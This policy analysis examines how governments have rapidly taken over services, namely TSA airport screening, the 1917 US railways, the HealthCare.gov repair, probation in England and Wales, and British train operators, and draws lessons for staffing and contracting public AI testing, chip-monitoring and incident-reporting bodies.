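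US airlines competed on fares, so they had a reason to buy the cheapest screening the FAA would accept. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to set standards for screening companies, but five years later it still hadn't issued the final rule.

### A one-year deadline

President Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* on 19 November 2001. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and settled a dispute over whether screeners should be federal employees. Under the compromise, federal staff would take over screening at all but five airports within a year, and airports could apply to switch back to contractors two years after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*.

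TSA started with more freedom than most new agencies. It could take over the airlines' contracts with screening companies, issue urgent rules without consulting anyone, and use the FAA's hiring and purchasing systems, which were more flexible than the standard federal ones.

TSA had very few people to use these powers. DHS OIG's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, says the agency started with 12 employees. TSA (2022) describes about 100 people working at folding tables in a basement that autumn. The larger figure probably includes staff on loan, since TSA relied heavily on executives borrowed from companies and other agencies.

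| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2001 | President Bush signs the Act |
| 17 February 2002 | TSA takes over screening from the airlines |
| 25 February 2002 | TSA hires a recruitment contractor |
| 30 April 2002 | First federal screeners start work, at Baltimore-Washington airport |
| 28 June 2002 | Rollout to other airports begins |
| 19 November 2002 | Deadline for federal passenger screeners |
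| 31 December 2002 | Deadline for screening all checked bags for explosives |
| 1 October 2003 | Deadline for clearing the backlog of background checks |

In February 2002, TSA took over the screening contracts at more than 420 airports, which let the existing screeners keep checkpoints open while the agency hired new ones. Reuters (2002) reported that passengers could see little change.

Hiring was slow at first. The Washington Post (2002) reported that by mid-June, almost seven months after the signing, TSA had hired about 1,300 people, and that the switch at Baltimore-Washington was unfinished after six weeks. By the autumn, TSA and its contractors were hiring about 5,000 screeners a week. The agency also replaced its first head, John Magaw, during this period, although the Act set a five-year term for the post.

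Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta declared the passenger screening deadline met on 18 November (*Remarks for the Honorable Norman Y. Mineta*, 2002). He had an interest in saying so, but the inspector general later agreed. TSA had 44,000 screeners by 18 November (Government Executive, *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them*, 2002) and about 56,000 by the end of the year.

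The government did not fully meet the deadline for screening baggage. The Washington Post (2002) reported that about 10 to 15 airports didn't have room for the explosive-detection machines. Congress authorised extensions, and some large airports used temporary arrangements while builders finished the permanent ones.

Private companies did much of the work of creating the public workforce. NCS Pearson, a testing company, recruited the screeners, and Lockheed Martin trained them and rebuilt checkpoints. An executive from FedEx led the deployment. Mineta said TSA couldn't have recruited and trained enough of its own staff to do this fieldwork.

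Training was short enough to fit the timetable. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that new screeners had 44 hours in the classroom and 60 on the job, about two and a half working weeks in total. The previous classroom requirement was 12 hours.

### The recruitment contract

When TSA invited bids to hire screeners in January 2002, it didn't know how many it needed and suggested that bidders assume a number from 28,000 to more than 50,000. NCS Pearson offered to hire 30,000 over 32 weeks, using its existing offices. TSA agreed to pay for the company's hours up to a ceiling of $104 million. This type of contract leaves the government with most of the risk of higher costs. The ceiling eventually rose to $741 million.

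The table compares the plan with the outcome, using the inspector general's figures. The cost per person is the contract ceiling divided by the number of people.

| | Plan, February 2002 | Outcome, end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 35,000 | 328,000 |
| People who qualified | 30,000 | 129,000 |
| Screeners hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Contract ceiling | $104 million | $741 million |
| Cost per person assessed | $2,970 | $2,260 |
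| Cost per screener hired | $3,470 | $13,170 |

The cost per hire nearly quadrupled, but the cost per person assessed fell by about a quarter. The bill grew mainly because Pearson assessed nine times as many people as planned. Pearson had expected 86 per cent of those assessed to qualify, but only 39 per cent did.

TSA also wanted a reserve to replace screeners who left. By the end of the year it had hired fewer than half of the people who qualified, so at the average cost per person, it had spent more than half of the money on people it hadn't yet hired. If a fifth of the screeners left each year, TSA would need about 11,000 replacements a year, and the reserve of roughly 73,000 would last more than six years. A large national reserve may still have too few people near a particular airport, because few would move across the country for the job.

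The lower cost per assessment doesn't show that the contract was good value. Within a month of signing it, TSA told Pearson to set up temporary assessment centres within two hours' drive of applicants' local airports. Pearson opened about 150, many in hotels, and billed $435 million for them. TSA hadn't compared this with the cost of using Pearson's own offices, and DHS OIG couldn't work out the difference afterwards.

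The most notorious site was a resort in Telluride, Colorado. Using it cost about $1.7 million, or nearly $11,000 for each person assessed, almost five times the average. Pearson's agent had looked at 13 hotels in four towns, but most couldn't offer rooms for long enough or get fast data lines installed in time. With a few more months, TSA could probably have used a cheaper site.

Officials later said the hotels were necessary because Pearson had failed to attract enough candidates to its own centres. A Washington Post story published in The Vindicator, *AIRPORT SECURITY Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?*, reports that internal documents conflicted with this account.

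When TSA signed the contract, its only contracting officer was also responsible for many other large contracts. The agency knew in April that the cost could reach $542 million but didn't formally raise the ceiling until September. In the meantime, its managers told Pearson to keep working without a guarantee of payment. Federal contract auditors later found $298 million of charges without adequate supporting documents and couldn't determine whether the total was reasonable. TSA settled for $144 million less than Pearson had billed.

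By 2005 TSA had 73 contracting staff and new rules for planning purchases. But DHS OIG's *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts* (2021) found that the agency had again failed to plan its requirements properly before awarding Accenture a 2016 recruitment contract worth up to $290 million. TSA had no one-year deadline for that contract, so haste can't fully explain the problems of 2002.

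### Background checks

TSA set a higher standard for background checks than the airlines had followed. Each screener was to pass a fingerprint check and a search of criminal, credit and terrorist records before starting, then two longer checks while working.

The agency couldn't keep track of all the screeners' background checks. In February 2003, its staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from Pearson and found original forms for over 20,000 screeners, which Pearson had never sent on, according to DHS OIG's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004). At the end of May, more than half of the 53,505 screeners were still missing at least one check, and 1,015, about 2 per cent, had no completed fingerprint check.

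In the files that inspectors examined, about two-thirds of screeners had started work before anyone ruled on their fingerprint results. The inspectors chose the files themselves because the records were too disorganised for a random sample, so this share can't be applied to the whole workforce.

The rush also led TSA to dismiss some screeners by mistake and to spend more than $7 million on unnecessary checks, many of them on people it never hired. Between about March and July 2003, 309 screeners challenged their dismissals, and 129 got their jobs back.

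The Act set a deadline for having screeners at work, and TSA met it partly by postponing background checks that weren't needed to meet it. By 1 October 2003, more than 22 months after the Act, TSA had largely cleared the backlog for three of the four checks. For the fourth, a contractor phoned employers, schools and references. About 41,000 screeners still needed this check at the end of May 2003, and TSA didn't plan to finish those by October. It had given priority to the other long check, which covered much of the same information.

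### Detection, turnover and waiting times

In tests reported in July 2002, screeners at 32 of the largest airports missed almost a quarter of fake weapons and explosives, according to GAO. TSA was in charge by then, but most screeners still worked for the old contractors. These test results are the closest thing to a published baseline for judging the federal workforce.

GAO found in September 2003 that TSA "collects little information" on how well its screeners detected threats and ran fewer covert tests than the FAA had, according to a news report quoted in View from the Wing's *General Accounting Office Report*. The government had replaced the entire screening workforce because of its poor performance, but couldn't show whether the new screeners were any better.

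Detection rates are still mostly secret, so the public evidence comes largely from leaks. In 2007 USA Today reported that screeners had missed about 75 per cent of simulated bombs and bomb parts at Los Angeles and 60 per cent at Chicago O'Hare, compared with 20 per cent at San Francisco, where the screeners worked for a contractor. In 2015 ABC News reported that TSA had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. These figures look much worse than those from 1987, but they don't show that screening had deteriorated, because the later testers hid objects in ways that made them harder to find.

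Turnover clearly fell, and by the mid-2000s roughly a fifth of federal screeners left each year. A workforce of 56,000 would need about 70,000 hires a year at the old turnover rate and about 11,000 at the new one. Pay probably explains much of the change, since federal screeners started on about $23,600 a year, nearly double what a full-time screener earned at $6 an hour. Some airports were still short of staff, which the president of the union AFGE blamed on low pay and a lack of full-time posts. The union has an interest in making that argument, but part-time jobs at awkward hours are hard to fill at any airport.

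Waiting times are harder to judge because they vary widely by airport and time of day. In a 2007 study, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon looked instead at how many people chose to fly. They found that federal passenger screening had little effect, while the new baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent. Passenger numbers are an indirect measure, but the result suggests that travellers minded the extra checks more than the change in who employed the screeners.

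### The airports that kept contractors

Five airports kept private screeners as a trial: San Francisco, Kansas City, Rochester, Tupelo and Jackson Hole. The trial was meant to test whether contractors under government supervision could match or beat federal screeners, according to DHS OIG's *Review of the TSA Passenger and Baggage Screening Pilot Program* (2004). In November 2004 TSA opened the arrangement to other airports as the Screening Partnership Program.

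Congress had left contractors few ways to operate differently. Private screeners had to meet the same requirements as federal ones and receive at least the same pay and benefits, and federal supervisors oversaw them. Rabkin (2004) told Congress in *Aviation Security* that the contractors had little flexibility to try new approaches. At the same hearing, the department's inspector general said that private and federal screeners performed about equally poorly. Because the trial compared employers doing nearly the same job in the same way, it couldn't show what contractors would do with more freedom.

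TSA paid a consultancy $442,521 in 2007 to compare cost and performance at airports with private and federal screeners, according to GAO. The study estimated that costs were about 17 per cent higher at the airports with private screeners. But it left out some of the government's costs, including workers' compensation, liability insurance and part of its pension bill, as SecurityInfoWatch reported from GAO's review. A contractor must include such costs in its price. The study also left out the corporate income tax that contractors pay, some of which returns to the government.

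When TSA improved its accounting in 2011, the apparent saving from using federal staff fell by more than four-fifths, to 3 per cent. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011) called the revised figures a more reasonable basis for comparison.

A House committee reached the opposite conclusion that June. It compared federal screening at Los Angeles with private screening at San Francisco and judged the private model cheaper and more efficient, according to HSToday's *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening* (2011). Two airports are too few to support that conclusion, because they differ in their buildings, flights and local job markets, any of which could affect how many passengers a screener handles in an hour.

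GAO had also told TSA to test whether differences in performance could be due to chance, FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* notes. This takes more tests than one might expect. Suppose that contractors really find 80 per cent of hidden objects and federal screeners find 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a study needs:

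tests per group = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The factor 7.84 comes from the two chosen probabilities. A few dozen tests at each of five airports would be far too few, and the real requirement would be higher because screeners at the same airport share managers and equipment.

TSA was slow even to monitor private screeners' performance against that of federal ones. GAO was still urging it to do so in *Screening Partnership Program* (2012), ten years after the first contracts. Grover (2014), in *Screening Partnership Program*, reported that monitoring had improved. In 2015, GAO found that a later independent study had drawn conclusions about all the airports it covered, even though many had missing data.

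The programme gives little reason to prefer either the government or contractors as the employer, because the better cost estimates are close together and nobody has published a sound comparison of detection. San Francisco's lower failure rate in the leaked tests is the best evidence for contractors, but it comes from one airport. The evidence for paying and training screeners better is stronger, although the takeover changed so much at once that no one can separate the effects.

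### How far the case applies to expert bodies

TSA could hire quickly because it offered nearly double the old wage for a job people could learn in weeks. About 1.4 million people applied for 53,000 posts, or 26 per post. UK AISI, by contrast, took 11 months to recruit 30 technical staff. People can't learn to draw out a frontier model's full abilities in a two-week course, and a government can't double what AI developers pay. A testing body with a strict deadline would therefore be tempted to hire people who can't do the work.

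TSA took over a screening service that was already running, including its contracts and staff. A government could similarly take over a contract with a private AI evaluator, but it might not gain the evaluator's access to models, because that access might depend on the developer's consent.

Screening is also much easier to measure than AI evaluation, because the person running a covert test knows there is a fake gun in the bag, while nobody knows in advance everything a new AI model can do. A testing body could partly get round this by giving its staff a model in which someone has hidden a dangerous ability and recording how often they find it. TSA's neglect of its own covert tests suggests that a new agency may not do this unless it has to.

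The problems with Pearson's contract are more likely to recur in a small expert body, which may have only one or two people who know how to buy services. Those people need to be in their jobs and clear about what the body wants before it signs a large contract. If the scope then changes, someone should have to estimate the cost before the contractor starts the new work.

The routine part of chip inspection is the part of AI oversight most like airport screening. A government could train hundreds of people in a few weeks to check serial numbers and seals, while a small team of specialists chose the sites and followed up on suspicious results. It should finish the inspectors' background checks before sending them out, because a smuggler would have good reason to get an accomplice hired as an inspector.

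## Other rapid public takeovers of critical services

TSA replaced nearly all airport screeners when it took over airport security, but most governments that take over a service quickly keep the staff and change who directs them. The United States did this with its railways in 1917, and Britain has done it with probation and a growing share of its trains. HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance, is a less close comparison because the federal government already owned the site and took back only the management of its repair.

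### American railways, 1917–1920

American railways couldn't move all the goods the country needed after it entered the First World War. Wagons carrying goods for Europe filled the yards near the eastern ports, often because no ship was ready to load, and other regions ran short of empty wagons. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* describes a system that faltered under wartime demand. Rival companies had little practice working together, and the law discouraged them from pooling traffic.

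President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law that funded the army. He issued the order on 26 December 1917, and it took effect two days later. Congress settled the terms the following March. Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the railways and never owned them. It guaranteed the owners an income equal to their average for the three years to June 1917.

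The new Railroad Administration was responsible for about two million workers. Its head, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, knew that officials couldn't direct them all from Washington, so he relied on the railway companies' own organisations, according to Financial History (2024). Walker Hines, who succeeded him in January 1919, came from the Santa Fe railway.

Federal managers could do things that the separate companies had not. They sent freight by the most direct route, whoever owned the track, and made railways share terminals. They cut passenger trains that duplicated each other and held goods back from ports until there was room for them. They had manufacturers build more than 100,000 wagons to standard designs.

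The jam cleared in the spring of 1918, but federal management may not have been the only cause. The winter had been one of the coldest on record in the east, and warmer weather would have freed frozen yards under any management. Freight traffic, measured in ton-miles, grew by about 9 per cent in 1917, the year the railways failed, and by less than 3 per cent in 1918. The railways carried little more under federal control, although they may have carried more of what the war needed, which the total doesn't show.

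The government lost about $1.1 billion on the takeover in 26 months, because the railways earned less than it had promised their owners. Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S* notes that McAdoo raised wages in May 1918, backdating the rise to January, and that his administration formally recognised an eight-hour day. The annual wage bill rose by roughly 65 per cent, from about $1.7 billion in 1917 to about $2.8 billion in 1919, while consumer prices rose by about a third. Freight charges went up by about a quarter in June 1918, but that didn't cover the extra cost. Private companies would also have faced wartime inflation, so federal control didn't cause the whole loss.

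The government returned the railways to the companies on 1 March 1920, with a six-month profit guarantee and more than $530 million in federal money. The encyclopedia entry *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* gives a favourable account, in which the railways ran efficiently and gained from new construction. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial, and notes that the government didn't repeat it in the Second World War. In that war the railways carried far more freight under their own managers, with better equipment and more cooperation between companies. This suggests that coordination mattered more than who was in charge, although the companies may have cooperated partly because they remembered 1917.

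### HealthCare.gov, 2013–2014

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013, and only six people enrolled that day. Visitors got error messages or pages that never loaded. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, had hired dozens of contractors to build the site and tried to coordinate them itself. The system had little monitoring, so few people at the agency could see which part was failing.

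The government could step in without a new law because it was the customer. About three weeks after HealthCare.gov launched, the White House put Jeffrey Zients, a former acting budget director, in charge of repairing it. He made QSSI, one of the existing contractors, responsible for coordinating the others and promised that the site would work for most users by the end of November.

A small group of engineers, some on leave from technology companies, joined the contractors' staff in a shared control room. They installed monitoring, met twice a day, and ranked the faults so that the worst got attention first. The contractors' programmers still wrote most of the fixes, more than 400 of them by 1 December. The figures below come from the health department's own progress reports.

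| Measure | Before the repair took hold | End of November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Time the site was available | About 43% in early November | About 95% |
| Requests that ended in an error | About 6% in October | Under 1% |
| Average response time | About 8 seconds in October | Under 1 second |

The department had an interest in reporting good numbers, and its availability figure left out planned maintenance. But enrolment supports the claim that the site recovered. About 27,000 people chose a plan through the federal site in October, and 5.4 million had done so by the end of the first enrolment period, according to Bliss (2016), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Finance*. The rise overstates the effect of the repair, because many people would have waited until the last few weeks even if the site had worked from the start.

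The health department's inspector general examined the HealthCare.gov failure in several reports. One found that CMS had spent nearly $800 million across 60 contracts and had skipped existing procedures that would have exposed problems earlier (Federal Times, *IG contracts doomed first HealthCare.gov site*, 2015). A later audit of 20 contracts worth $605 million found that mistakes by CMS had let contractors' delays go unnoticed and unauthorised costs build up, according to Healthcare Dive.

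The HHS Office of Inspector General's *HealthCare.gov* (2016) treats the lack of clear leadership as the most serious fault. CMS officials received warnings before the launch, but nobody had both a full understanding of the project and the authority to delay or shrink it. After the launch, officials and contractors began working as one team, regardless of who employed them.

HealthCare.gov remained expensive after the repair, and private companies continued to run it. GAO found that the main contract to build the site had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million. CMS replaced that contractor, CGI Federal, with Accenture in January 2014, and the estimated cost of the new contract rose from $91 million to $175 million within months. The repair's lasting effect was to build the government's own expertise, as some of the repair team helped start the US Digital Service, a White House unit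 of technologists, in August 2014.

### Probation in England and Wales, 2021

Probation officers supervise people serving a sentence outside prison or released from prison on conditions. In 2014 ministers split the service in England and Wales, giving most high-risk offenders to a public body and the rest to 21 privately led companies. Over half of the company cases inspectors examined were unsatisfactory on some key aspect of quality, according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *A new dawn for probation?* (2021). The inspectorate blamed tight budgets, falling officer numbers and high caseloads.

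The government ended the companies' contracts early and merged probation services into one public service on 26 June 2021, about a year after it announced the full plan. In *Monday 28th June 2021*, the justice secretary, Buckland (2021), said that nearly 8,000 staff and nearly 200 buildings had transferred, and cited an extra £155 million in each of two years. The staff came from 54 organisations, according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *A thematic review of work to prepare for the unification of probation services* (2021).

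The handover went well. In *Significant challenges remain for newly unified Probation Service* (2022), HM Inspectorate of Probation judged that officials had managed the preparations properly, but reported that some former company staff later said they felt like "second-class citizens".

The service then got worse on most available measures. The table uses figures from *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

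| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (July 2021–March 2022) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) |
| Inspected cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm | 60% (2018–19) | 28% (2024) |
| Probation officer posts vacant | 14% (September 2021) | 21% (March 2025) |
| Community cases rated high or very high risk | 12% (June 2021) | 22% (December 2024) |
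| Staff leaving in a year | 6.2% (to March 2021) | 9.3% (to March 2025) |
| Sick days per employee in a year | 8.9 (to March 2021) | 13.2 (to March 2025) |

Some of these comparisons are rough because the set of targets, the inspectors' methods and the areas they visited all changed. The inspection baseline also dates from more than two years before the merger, so part of the decline may have happened before the merger, during the pandemic. But a change of method seems unlikely to explain a fall as large as that from 60 to 28 per cent, and the service's own audits also found weak risk management.

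Vacancies rose even though the service hired more officers. It had about 4,290 officers in September 2021, and its vacancy rate of 14 per cent implies a target of roughly 5,000. By March 2025 it had 5,636 officers and a target of 7,115. The number of officers grew by 31 per cent and the target by 43 per cent, so the shortage doubled from about 700 to 1,479.

The public service had inherited severe staff shortages from both the companies and the old public body. A trainee can take up to 27 months to qualify, so even a record intake in 2021 did little to reduce caseloads before late 2023. Managers also based their staffing targets on what they could afford. A £26 million funding shortfall made them scale back new software that would have saved officers time.

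In 2024 officials discovered that they had underestimated the staff needed to supervise sentences by about 34 per cent, or 5,400 full-time posts. Given how many staff were actually at work, this suggests that the service had been running with around half the people it needed for that job, according to the National Audit Office. The service had reported officers' workloads at 118 per cent of capacity, which must have been far too low.

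Managers coped by supervising some people less. From April 2024 they generally suspended contact with offenders in the last third of their time on licence, except for those in the highest-risk groups. A second scheme a year later ended supervision of some lower-risk people after 16 weeks. Nobody has yet evaluated how these changes affected reoffending.

The probation service cost £1.45 billion in 2023–24 and remains in public hands. Officials are trying to cut workloads by a quarter, but the Public Accounts Committee doubts that this will be enough (*Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales*, February 2026). Total staff rose by 6.3 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to HM Prison and Probation Service (2026), but there were about 200 fewer qualified officers in December 2025 than in March. In November, members of the union Napo voted to strike over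 pay and workloads (Jones, *Probation staff vote to strike amid fury over pay and workloads*).

### British train operators since 2018

Private companies ran most British passenger trains from the 1990s under contracts with the government. Under the Railways Act 1993, ministers had to keep trains running if a contract ended and no private company took over. They used a government-owned holding company, now called DfT Operator, which had its own experienced rail managers.

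UK ministers took over rail services from private operators four times between 2018 and 2023. The operator on the east coast main line had promised to pay the government more than it could earn from the line. At Southeastern, officials found that the owner had failed to declare more than £25 million it owed the government. The other two, Northern and TransPennine Express, lost their contracts mainly because of bad service.

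The transfer of control on the east coast took 39 days from the announcement in May 2018, and the TransPennine transfer took 17 days in 2023. Drivers, trains and local managers stayed in place, and passengers who hadn't followed the news could have missed the change.

A 2024 act made public ownership the normal outcome when a train operator's contract ends. South Western Railway, c2c and Greater Anglia became publicly owned in 2025, and West Midlands Trains followed in February 2026. Scotland and Wales have also taken over their main operators.

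The table shows the share of trains cancelled in early 2026. The figures come from CILT(UK)'s *Are privately owned rail operators more likely to cancel their journeys* (2026) and the IET's *Britain's worst performing rail operators are all privately owned, official data shows* (2026), which both use official data.

| Operator | Owner in early 2026 | Trains cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Hull Trains | Private | 1.3% |
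| Chiltern | Private | 1.5% |
| ScotRail | Public since 2022 | 1.6% |
| c2c | Public since July 2025 | 1.6% |
| Greater Anglia | Public since October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Southeastern | Public since 2021 | 1.8% |
| TransPennine Express | Public since 2023 | 3.9% |
| Govia Thameslink | Private | 4.4% |
| East Midlands Railway | Private | 4.8% |
| Avanti West Coast | Private | 6.4% |
| CrossCountry | Private | 6.8% |

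The five worst operators and the two best were all private. CILT(UK) also presents TransPennine as doing considerably better than its private counterparts. It did better than CrossCountry and Avanti, but worse than the national rate of 3.2 per cent given in the Office of Rail and Road's *Passenger rail performance* (2026).

Greater Anglia and c2c were already among the most reliable operators under private owners, so their low scores are very weak evidence of how well the state has run them. The routes differ too. CrossCountry's trains run the length of the country over busy lines and are held up by other operators' delays, while c2c runs a compact commuter network into London.

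Changes over time are more informative, and they don't show that either public or private operators did better. In the year to March 2026, national cancellations fell from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent. Two public operators had the largest improvement (Northern, 2.3 percentage points) and the largest deterioration (Caledonian Sleeper, 2.1 points). Public operators also had the largest gain in punctuality (Transport for Wales, up 4.6 points) and the largest loss (Caledonian Sleeper, down 8.0). National punctuality didn't change, with 84.8 per cent of station stops within three minutes of the timetable.

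Northern's gain came more than five years after its transfer to public ownership in March 2020. It kept its old staffing agreements, which let many crews choose whether to work on Sundays, so it continued to cancel weekend trains for lack of crew.

In January 2026 the transport minister told Parliament that the effect of public ownership would take time to show in the trends (Mather 2026, *Railways*). Later that month Mather said that operators under DfT Operator were more reliable than the department's private contractors, but that every operator the department funded, public or private, had missed at least one performance benchmark since April 2025.

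Ministers expected ending private ownership to save up to £150 million a year in fees, or roughly 1 per cent of what it costs to run the trains. The government had already been covering most operators' costs and collecting their fares since the pandemic, so the transfers moved less financial risk to taxpayers than the word "nationalisation" suggests. The transfers are meant to be permanent, and the public operators are due to join a new national body, Great British Railways.

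### The selection problem

Governments usually take over a service when it is at its worst. Some of its problems will have been temporary, such as those caused by a hard winter or illness among drivers, so the service would probably have improved somewhat even under its old owners. Anyone who compares the year before a takeover with the year after will credit the new owner with that improvement too.

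A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. If r measures how closely operators' results in one year match their results in the next, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, then:

expected result next year = average + r × (this year's result − average)

Suppose the average operator cancels 4 per cent of its trains and a failing one cancels 12 per cent. If r is 0.5, the failing operator should cancel about 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 per cent next year with no change of ownership. If the state takes over and cancellations drop to 5 per cent, only three points of the seven-point improvement go beyond what one would have expected without the takeover.

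TransPennine's recovery was bigger than this. Its cancellations had fallen by about three-quarters by mid-2025, to around 4 per cent, which implies a starting rate near 16 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the rate should have fallen only to about 10 per cent. Some of the additional improvement may still have been unrelated to ownership, because a dispute with drivers over overtime had caused many of the cancellations and the company ran fewer trains for part of the recovery.

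The federal repair of HealthCare.gov probably made a difference, because a similar state website failed and didn't recover within months. Oregon had hired a contractor to build its own insurance website for the same deadline, and that site also failed at launch. It never let ordinary applicants enrol online from start to finish, and in April 2014 the state decided to switch to the federal site. However, one state is a small comparison group, and Oregon had much less money and political attention to spend on the problem.

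The selection problem makes probation's record look worse. Probation was taken over at a low point, so it should have improved a little by itself, but it declined. The most plausible excuse is that its work got harder, with more high-risk offenders and a series of early prison releases. These changes could explain much of the decline, but not why managers misjudged their staffing needs by a third.

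The British rail transfers since 2025 offer a better test than any of the earlier cases, because the end dates of contracts largely decide which operator moves next. Researchers can compare operators that have moved with those still waiting:

effect of transfer = change at transferred operators − change at operators still waiting

This comparison controls for anything that affects the whole network, such as the weather or a national pay deal. It works only while some operators are still private, and researchers need at least a year of data on each side of a transfer because cancellations vary with the seasons. They also need to get the transfer dates right. South Western Railway's punctuality fell by 2.1 points in April to June 2025, but the company was private until 25 May, so the fall can't simply be attributed to public ownership.

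### Handover and improvement

The railways could change hands in two days and TransPennine in 17 because their existing staff stayed on. TSA had to recruit a new workforce, which took a year.

The state also did better when its managers knew the work, whether or not they were career officials. McAdoo used railway executives, DfT Operator employed people who had run trains, and Zients brought in engineers who had kept large websites running. CMS's own managers had been in charge of HealthCare.gov for years without that experience.

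Probation had both advantages, since its staff moved across and the public half of the service already had directors who understood supervision. They managed the transfer smoothly, but the service then declined for four years under them. Staff and managers who know the work can keep a service going, but a takeover does not by itself fix a shortage of them. The government had to fund more officers, better software and training time separately, and it funded less of each than the service needed.

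How to judge a takeover therefore depends on its purpose. Wilson mainly wanted to keep trains moving, and the early British rail transfers had a similar aim. Ministers promised that public probation would protect people better, which is much harder to deliver.

### Conditions in AI testing and monitoring

A government that took over a private AI evaluator such as Irregular would get a small company whose value is mostly in what its staff know. Railway workers in 1917 and probation officers in 2021 had few other employers who wanted their skills, so most of them stayed. Employees of an AI evaluator who dislike the new owner can join an AI developer, probably at higher pay. British employers usually have to preserve the pay of staff who transfer to them, but the federal pay limit would make it hard for an American agency to do the same.

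A government that took over an AI evaluator could acquire its test networks, question sets and records if the evaluator owned them. The government might not get the evaluator's access to unreleased models, except in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access.

UK AISI comes closest to having managers who know the work, since its staff already run the same kinds of test. It could probably keep a failing evaluator's tests going for a few months, much as DfT Operator keeps trains running. CAISI has the knowledge but no permanent director and very little money. New York's DIGIT has barely begun to hire, so it would be in CMS's position, responsible for a technical service that few of its own staff could judge.

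Chip monitoring would probably be easier to hand over quickly. If Congress requires companies to verify where their chips are, the system would consist mostly of servers, software and customer records, which depend less on a few individuals. BIS already employs people who know the smuggling routes. But location alerts would add to its backlog of unfinished checks unless it got the staff to investigate them.

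No private company has been running a general service that collects confidential incident reports from developers, so governments have hardly anything to take over. An office such as Cal OES or DIGIT has to build such a service.

Most governments want AI testing to become better and more complete, so their situation is closer to the probation case than to the railways. But continuity would matter if an evaluator collapsed, or lost the trust of developers, a few weeks before a major release. Britain could transfer train operators to public control in under three weeks because it had a legal duty to step in and a public company ready to take over. No AI testing body has an equivalent arrangement. A government could create part of one by including a right to step in in its testing contracts and having the contractor store current copies of its tests and records with a public team.
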